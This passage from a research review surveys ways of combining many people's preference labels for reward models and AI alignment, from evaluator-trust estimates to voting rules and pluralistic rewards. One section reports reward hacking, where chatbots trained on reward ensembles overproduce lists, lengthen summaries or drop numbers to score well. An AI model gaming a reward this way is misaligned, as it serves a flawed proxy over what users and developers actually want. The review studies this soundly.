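where d_i is the current reward gap in favour of the item that the evaluator chose in comparison i. It is negative if they chose the lower-scoring item. The number κ_i comes from the previous round and equals 1/4 when that round predicted an even chance. Suppose someone has judged three pairs, each with a gap of 1, and chose the higher-scoring item twice. Starting from even chances, their competency becomes 1 / (2 × 0.75) = 0.67. If they had chosen it only once, the result would be −0.67, and the method would start counting their choices in reverse. One click decides the sign, which is a serious problem in datasets where many people give few labels. Shejole and colleagues add a prior that keeps estimates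 from becoming extreme.

They report that their method is strongly robust to random and adversarial evaluators on real and synthetic data. But it estimates a separate reward for each item in a fixed list, and a chatbot's answers are nearly all new, so using it for a chatbot would require a network that scores unfamiliar answers.

When people judge only answers to their own questions, Cai and Li propose estimating each user's attentiveness by having them compare answers from two different models. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user who picks it 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5, halfway between guessing and full care. Even after 100 comparisons, the estimate's typical error is about 0.25. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style would also look inattentive, and the method would discard their labels.

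### Reward models that check human labels

In other work, reward models vote on whether existing labels are correct. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* corrected labels this way, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in detail in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset, changing only the order of the training examples, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. The models therefore represent different training runs rather than different people.

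For about 25% of the pairs, the ten models' average reward was higher for the answer that the human evaluator had rejected, even though all ten had trained on that evaluator's label. In one example, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently. The evaluator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice, but the models' average reward was 5.86 higher for the advice.

The models can contradict a label they were trained on because they also learned from thousands of similar pairs, so each one in effect predicts the label the crowd would usually give. The check therefore catches labeling mistakes well, but it also flags sincere evaluators with unusual tastes.

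Wang and colleagues compared the human labels in a separate part of the dataset with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4's choices matched 96% of the labels that the reward models' scores most strongly supported and only 16% of those the scores most strongly contradicted. A new reward model trained only on the 20% of labels with the least support had below-chance accuracy on other pairs. Reversing or softening those labels improved the results.

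Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the same dataset with eight high-scoring reward models from different developers. These models are more varied than ten runs of one design, but they don't represent individual people either. The table shows how many of the eight matched the human label.

| Models that agreed | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
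|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| 1 to 3 | 14% | 31% | 19% |
| 4 to 7 | 37% | 39% | 37% |
| All 8 | 42% | 22% | 37% |

In total, a majority of the models disagreed with about 26% of the labels, close to the figure from the ten training runs. Ordinary disagreement between people could explain a rate this high. Wang and colleagues report that evaluators in such projects agree with one another 60% to 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, that level of agreement implies that 18% to 28% of labels are wrong.

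Three people then re-examined 160 of the pairs and could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. When no model had supported the original label and most of the three people also opposed it, the label was a plain mistake in 64% of cases. The rest involved subjective questions, different standards or two bad answers. Two bad answers were especially common among the harmlessness pairs, where the reward models had no way to reject both. Split votes among the models on those pairs don't necessarily mean that the human evaluator was careless.

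With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama-3 model trained on data cleaned automatically using this analysis won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. High-scoring reward models are often trained on datasets of AI judgements, such as UltraFeedback, so the committee and the judge may share preferences that most people don't have.

### Models of different people's preferences

The closest counterpart to Pref-GUIDE in text comes from federated learning, in which people's devices train on private data and send only the updated model to a server. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains selectors, which are models that read two answers and pick one. The simpler version, FedBis, averages everyone's updates into a single selector. FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors, each with a group of people with similar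 preferences. These selectors vote on new pairs of answers, and the chatbot trains on the majority labels with DPO.

Each voter in FedBiscuit is a selector that represents a different group of people. The server assigns each person to the selector that best predicts their choices, then moves some people to keep the groups equal in size.

Grouping people can change which option wins. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, and 51% of the people in two of them prefer A, while everyone in the third prefers B. If each selector follows its group's majority, A wins two votes to one with the support of only 34% of the people. A vote share of 0.67 would overstate A's support in the same way, since it counts each group's choice and not how divided the group was.

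One test used summaries that 53 real people had compared. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained chatbot's summary to a human-written one. Before this training, it preferred the Gemma chatbot's summary 67% of the time and the LLaMA-2 chatbot's 77% of the time.

| Selector | Chatbot | One averaged selector | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | Gemma | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
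| Qwen-2 | LLaMA-2 | 89.6% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemma | LLaMA-2 | 86.2% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2 | Gemma | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-2 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

The averaged selector beat both the three-voter and five-voter votes in four of the six rows, and three voters beat five in all six. Wu and colleagues think voting helped little because the evaluators had met regularly to agree on standards.

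Each of the five selectors also got only about a fifth of the training that the single one did, because five people took part in each of the 500 rounds regardless of the number of selectors. This is a common drawback of training separate models, and it may explain why adding selectors made the results worse. Giving every selector as much training as the single one would show whether voting itself caused the decline.

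In a second test, on question answering, Wu and colleagues simulated 200 "clients" by dividing Reddit posts among them by topic, and used the number of likes as the preference. The best vote beat the best averaged selector with the LLaMA-2 chatbot, 5.63% to 5.25%, but lost with Gemma, 4.14% to 4.58%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so these differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

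### Errors that every reward model shares

A language model trained on a learned reward tends to find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. An answer that one reward model scores too highly may get a lower score from others, so combining several should help. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps.

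The experiment used five language models, each pretrained with a different random seed, which also gave each one a different sample of text. Each was then fine-tuned into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, making 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 learned from the same human preferences, so the voters represent training runs rather than people. The reward models were about equally accurate on answers similar to their training data. They disagreed much more on answers from a chatbot trained to maximize the score from one of them, especially if they came from different pretrained models.

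Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of reward models in groups of five and used the average to pick the best of many candidate summaries. They then used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries with the original model's ordinary summaries.

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from the same original model | 87.3% |
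| Five reward models from different original models | 90% |

More varied models thus gave more than twice the improvement. But some forms of reward hacking persisted in every group. About 8% of the answers in the human data for a helpful assistant contained lists, and evaluators had preferred and rejected such answers about equally often. After training on the average of five reward models, roughly half of the assistant's answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. But models trained to write factually accurate summaries wrote short ones that left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

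All the reward models had learned similar associations, so they agreed on these answers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that such groups tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers but can agree confidently, and wrongly, on answers unlike any in the training data. For those unfamiliar answers, unanimous agreement is weak evidence that the models are right.

A small shared error can have a large effect because chatbot training multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$. If a model writes lists 8% of the time and β is 10, a shared reward gap of 0.24 in favor of lists raises that to 50%. In a single comparison, the same gap would raise an evaluator's chance of choosing the list from 50% to 56%, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

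Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if reward models' errors are unbiased, training on the models' average reward approaches the result of training on the true reward as more models are added. If the models share an error, the average approaches the true reward plus that error, and reward hacking persists.

Some shared errors come from the human evaluators. Any reward model trained on people's labels can learn their preference for assertive answers over factual ones. In the summarization data of Eisenstein and colleagues, people preferred summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more from the source, and training exaggerated both tendencies. If evaluators often reward flattery, separate models trained on each evaluator's labels will reward it too, and the models' vote will be nearly unanimous.

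### Why independent models can still agree on the wrong answer

Different recent language models share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of one model do. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi models solve the same problems separately and took the most common answer. On one mathematics competition, that answer was right 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority of 12 attempts by Qwen alone. The study combined separately developed models, which solved problems instead of predicting people's preferences.

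Liu also measured how often every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of the questions from two mathematics competitions, 3% of graduate-level science questions, and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Liu attributes the 14% to wrong answers coinciding because each question has only ten options. That explanation seems insufficient, because four wrong answers spread randomly over nine options would all match only once in 729 cases. Shared misconceptions, or mistakes in the answer key or grading, are more likely causes. The panel's accuracy on this test was 46%, which is surprisingly low for such models.

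Voting works well in mathematics partly because wrong answers scatter while right ones coincide. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so all judges who make a mistake on a pair agree with one another. In Liu's formula, the chance that all M judges are wrong is then

$$\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

where a is their average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time. With independent errors, four judges would all be wrong on 0.4% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.3, they are all wrong on 4.8%, and eight judges on 1.7%. A developer who sees only the votes would take these pairs for the most reliable labels in the dataset.

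### Reducing shared errors

Outside evidence can correct such labels, but more votes from the same kind of judge can't, since they contain no sign of the error. Eisenstein and colleagues discovered the lists by comparing the trained model's answers with the original human data. A second check used the language model PaLM 2, a judge that had not learned from the same preferences, and revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. Cai and Li suggest collecting a few dozen expert labels to find out how often the stronger model gives the better answer, because users' choices alone don't show whether the models differ only slightly or the users are careless.

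More varied evaluators, such as reward models built from different base models or people with different knowledge, help if some of them don't share the error. Fifty people who can't check a medical claim won't correct one another, but adding a pharmacist could correct the error if the method gives the pharmacist enough weight on medical questions.

Another approach is to improve people's judgements before any vote. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists three current proposals: asking people only questions they can easily answer, giving them an AI assistant while they judge, and letting an AI give most of the feedback under limited human supervision. Even a modest improvement in people's accuracy can reverse a vote. If each of 51 independent evaluators picks the accurate answer 40% of the time when a false one sounds more confident, the majority is right only 7%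 of the time. Raising each evaluator's accuracy to 60% by helping them check facts makes the majority right 93% of the time. But if everyone uses the same assistant, its mistakes introduce a new error that all the evaluators share.

The same paper proposes modelling what evaluators know, so that training relies less on judgements they lack the knowledge to make well. A developer can also model a known bias. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, a 2019 method that estimates how much irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen, influence each evaluator. Position is an easy case because nobody wants it to affect the reward. A developer could treat answer length the same way, but would first have to decide whether people choose long answers by mistake or because they find them more useful.

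## When evaluators want different things

The coaches in GUIDE disagreed about how well an agent was playing, but presumably they all wanted it to find the treasure. People who give away surplus food or argue about taxes may disagree about the goal itself. Several research groups have built systems for such cases that use a model of each person's views in place of the person.

### Averaging a million moral judgements

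The Moral Machine website showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that decides such cases. A list of 23 numbers describes each outcome, including how many characters of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. For each person, the researchers fitted 23 weights β, which give the chance of preferring outcome x to outcome z:

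$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which has almost the same shape as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model.

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of 1.3 million individual models into one model, because a car with failed brakes has no time to run them all. The averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda count of the individual models in 98% of test dilemmas with two possible outcomes and 95% of those with ten.

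The average is therefore a good substitute for a vote among the models, but the test doesn't show how well the models represent the people. Each person had answered only about 14 questions. Some set of 23 weights will nearly always fit 14 answers perfectly, so the size of the weights depends on when the fitting stops, as with the coaches' models. People whose weights happen to be larger have more influence on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few, and point to later work that predicted people's choices better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution.

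Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object to averaging even if every model is perfect. They consider a majority and a minority whose members agree among themselves, and represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The averaged arrow lies closer to the majority's, and the minority wins a dispute only if the two outcomes differ in a direction where the averaged arrow and the minority's favor the same outcome. The table applies their model to a minority of 30%.

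| Share of cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins under averaging | Disputes it wins under majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 30% | 0% |
| 50% | 26% | 0% |
| 83% | 13% | 0% |

The minority gets less than its share, and the shortfall is worst when the groups disagree most. A consensus reward trained on vote shares can have the same shortfall. For example, with three features and outcomes spread evenly over a sphere, the Borda count ranks the outcomes exactly as the averaged weights do. Training on majority labels is worse for the minority, which then gets nothing.

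The majority can also win the remaining disputes by exaggerating its preferences. If the groups disagree half the time, the 70% can report weights tilted 25 degrees from their true ones, away from the minority's, and the average then matches what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. This assumes that people know the group sizes and can report their weights directly, which is unlikely for a visitor clicking through 13 dilemmas but more plausible for a company's regular evaluators.

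If evaluators split 70–30, a long series of decisions can give each group influence in proportion to its size, which a single decision can't do. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses voting rules intended to achieve this and tests them on the Moral Machine data about car crashes, with each country represented by one model that votes. The paper warns that its results don't justify using such models to automate moral decisions.

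### Twenty-three models share out food

The food-donation system for which Kahng and colleagues studied voting rules involved far fewer people, each of whom had to do much more. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year on *WeBuildAI* with the staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations of 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Its dispatchers chose by hand which organisation got each donation, and 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations.

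Participants compared pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, size and other factors. The researchers fitted a weight for each factor, as in the Moral Machine work. Participants could then write their own scoring rule. Those who did saw both models, without being told which was which, and each model's predictions for 50 new pairs. They then picked the model that represented them better.

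Ten of the 15 people who reached this stage chose the learned model, and five chose their own rule. For the 14 with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers on average, and the written rules predicted 78%. But the learned models' accuracy ranged from 56%, barely better than guessing, to 94%. Without a check like this, the vote would include models that misrepresent their owners.

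A weighted Borda count combines the models' rankings of the eligible recipients. The participants set the weights. All but one thought influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each one's model counted about eight times as much as a donor's and five times as much as a recipient organisation's.

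Participants mostly approved. Some called the Borda count democratic, although the researchers had avoided that word when explaining it, and all of them said that the organisation's openness to different groups increased their trust. One volunteer was less happy because she had given most weight to poverty, income and access to food, and saw that the staff had not. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but Lee and colleagues report that her trust in the organisation fell. She also had no way to judge whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had.

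In a simulation that replayed 1,760 past donations, the median recipient got four donations under the algorithm and two under the human dispatchers, and average travel did not increase. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means that one recipient gets everything. The people who eat the food had no vote, because the recipient organisations represented them.

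### Statements that a whole group can accept

Language models allow another kind of compromise because they can write new options as well as choose between existing ones. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters then used the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.

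A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, using that person's written opinion as part of its input, so it didn't need separate training for each person. This approach works even with little data per person and puts all the scores on one model's scale, but it relies on a paragraph of text to convey what each person wants.

A welfare function combines the predictions into one score for the group. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person i, the score is

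$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where α sets how much inequality matters. At α = 0 this is the ordinary mean. At α = 1 the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit the score approaches the agreement of the least satisfied person. Suppose four people would rate statement A at 5 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate statement B at 4.

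| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 votes | 1 vote | A |
| Mean (α = 0) | 4.2 | 4.0 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 3.6 | 4.0 | B |
| Least satisfied person (α = ∞) | 1.0 | 4.0 | B |

In the main tests, which used the mean, people preferred the selected statements more than 70% of the time to those of an untrained model with suitable prompts. When participants compared three selected statements with the rest of their group's written opinions, they preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time. When a group began on different sides of a question, everyone at least mildly agreed with the same statement in 41% of cases.

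The welfare function accounts for only part of the improvement in people's agreement ratings. In a regression on those ratings, training the model on well-written statements had an effect of 0.40, while choosing the best of 16 candidates added only 0.12. Replacing the mean with the other welfare functions did not reliably change the average rating or the lowest.

The clearest evidence about minorities comes from statements that the system wrote without seeing everyone's opinion. The people it left out rated their agreement about half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than those it included, though both groups rated the writing about equally good. So the statements reflected the particular opinions the system saw, which put the people it left out at a disadvantage.

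The Habermas Machine develops this approach. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small British groups discussing Brexit, immigration and other divisive subjects. It predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements, then combines the rankings with the Schulze method. This voting rule picks the statement that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and still produces a winner if there isn't. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

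In experiments with 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. The groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions. Although the rule follows majorities, dissenting views featured prominently in the statements.

The last result probably depends more on the writing than on the voting. A language model can add a sentence that answers the minority's objection, and then both sides may rank the new statement first. Evaluators who vote on two clips of a robot have no such third option. The round of criticism also matters because it lets the real people object to a statement chosen using predictions of their votes. Kahng and colleagues showed that errors in those predictions can change the result under rules like Schulze's.

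Most replies concern what the machine leaves out. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that, despite much speculation, few studies have measured how well language models mediate deliberation.

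### The case for one consensus, and against it

A car can't both swerve and stay in its lane, so someone's preference has to lose. Defenders of a single consensus say that an explicit vote is at least a visible way to decide. Anyone can see that the staff of 412 Food Rescue held 46% of the votes and argue that this is too much. Pooling also gives some people more weight than others, but nobody chose those weights and few people see them. Noothigattu and colleagues add an argument from Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that a combination of many people's moral views may be better than any one person's, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out.

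Critics object that evaluators who disagree with the consensus aren't always making mistakes. Combining the reward models removes a minority's sincere view in the same way it removes a careless answer, and a developer who looks only at the final reward can't tell which has happened. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) add in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that training a chatbot on a single reward amplifies the majority's view, because the chatbot learns to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time.

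Some methods go further and reverse dissenters' labels, which Hosseini and colleagues warn their own TriTrust-PBRL can do. Suppose seven evaluators prefer A and three sincerely prefer B. An equal vote gives A 70%. If a method assigns the three a trust of −1, it turns their labels for B into labels for A, so the result looks unanimous and the three are worse off than if they had not taken part.

The defenders' argument is strongest when the same action affects everyone, as with a robot in a shared kitchen. It is weaker for a chatbot, which can answer two users differently. Their claim about openness also applies more to the vote than to the later steps. The table of votes is easy to read, but the consensus reward is a neural network trained on that table, and the agent's behaviour is a further step removed from the votes.

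### Keeping more than one reward

Developers who don't need a single action can keep several rewards. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting people into clusters with similar preferences and fitting one reward model to each cluster. Larger clusters supply more data per model but fit each member less well. Suppose, for example, that people's true rewards vary around the average with a variance of 0.5, and that a model's error variance is 1 divided by the number of people who share it.

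| 100 people share | Error from limited data | Error from ignoring differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 models, one each | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 models, if clusters capture 80% of the differences | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 models, if clusters capture none | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 model | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Clustering evaluators helps a lot if the clusters match real divisions, and hurts slightly if they don't. Halpern and colleagues doubt that clusters usually match, because people with the same background often disagree and one person's preferences change with the context. Someone also has to decide which cluster's model a new user gets.

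*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) still trains one policy, but protects the worst-off group. It looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]$$

where $r_g$ is the reward of group g. The majority can no longer buy a small gain with a large loss to a minority. But the price can be steep. If one policy gives nine groups a reward of 8 and the tenth a reward of 4, and another gives all ten 4.5, the method chooses the second and the average falls from 7.6 to 4.5.

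The method must also compare rewards across groups, although separately fitted rewards share no common scale. Using the minimum makes it sensitive to bad models. If 50 groups are actually equally satisfied and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will typically be more than 2 points too low. The policy would then sacrifice other groups' satisfaction for whichever group had the lowest estimate.

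Halpern and colleagues instead keep a set of reward functions that disagree in the same proportions as the population. For every pair of answers, if 70% of people prefer one, reward functions holding about 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. They call this pairwise calibration. A set doesn't need many functions to achieve this. If a developer could draw k people at random and use their true rewards, the share preferring an answer would have a variance of at most 1/(4k), so 25 people would typically come within 10 percentage points of the real split.

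True rewards aren't available, so the researchers train the reward functions one at a time, each on the part of the split that the earlier ones don't explain. On four datasets, mixtures of two to four reward models often matched the recorded splits better than any single reward could if it assigned the whole vote in each pair to one answer. This is a weak comparison, because a single consensus reward trained on vote shares can also predict a 70–30 split. The mixture's main advantage is that a developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward. The system can then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick a chatbot at random in proportion to its reward's weight in the mixture.

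Random choice gives a 30% minority its way 30% of the time. Feffer and colleagues note that a related scheme, which follows one randomly chosen person, also removes any reason to lie. They also cite the long-standing objection that it leaves too much to chance. Few people would want a car's behaviour in a crash to depend on a random draw. Halpern and colleagues themselves say that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer, or none, is often safer than a calibrated one.

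Calibration also preserves errors. Suppose a dataset shows a 50–50 split on every pair among answers A, B and C. Half the people may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so nobody wants B most. The two rankings may instead be B, A, C and C, A, B, so nobody wants A most. Or everyone may have been guessing. All three cases produce the same splits, so nobody can tell from the splits alone whether there is any disagreement worth preserving.

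### Telling an error from a different value

Asking the same person the same question again separates guessing from stable disagreement. Let $p_j$ be the chance that evaluator j picks A on a given pair, and let v be the variance of $p_j$ across people. If the two answers are independent apart from the person's own leaning, then

$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement between two people} = 2v$$

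Suppose 60% of all answers favour A. Two different people will then agree 52% of the time. If people also agree with their own earlier answers only 52% of the time, there is no sign that they differ from one another. If they always repeat themselves, v is 0.24 and all of the disagreement is stable. If they repeat themselves 84% of the time, v is 0.16, so stable differences account for two thirds of the disagreement. People should have forgotten their first answer when they are asked again, or they will look more consistent than they are.

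Bakker and colleagues had everyone rate each statement twice and left the least consistent people out when training the reward model. That removes careless raters, but it may also remove people who are honestly torn.

Questions with known answers can also catch mistakes that an evaluator makes consistently, provided that the answers don't depend on the values in dispute. For chatbots, these questions can test whether evaluators notice factual errors. In the food-donation study, everyone gave priority to poorer areas and the groups all put weight on short distances, but people disagreed about whether to favour large organisations. A fair test would therefore offer two recipients of the same size that differ only in that one is nearer and in a poorer area. Anyone who often picks the other one has probably misread the question or stopped paying attention. A test that treated the larger organisation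 as the right answer would only measure agreement with whoever wrote it.

The two checks work best together. Before reversing the labels of an evaluator with negative trust, a developer could check whether that person answers consistently when asked the same question again and passes the known-answer questions. If they do both, a different aim is a better explanation than sabotage, though a saboteur who recognised the test questions could pass them too.

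Stated reasons help with what remains. In the sessions that Lee and colleagues ran, one volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When writing out a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, so those earlier choices were errors by the volunteer's own standard. One of the recipients' representatives trusted his written rule over the learned model, although the model predicted 90% of his answers and the rule only 76%. He thought policy should come from principles and that his case-by-case answers were unreliable.

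A member of staff made the opposite choice. Her written rule favoured poor areas, while her comparisons gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought travel time mattered more in practice. In both cases, the data showed that what the person said conflicted with what they chose, but only that person could say which was the mistake.
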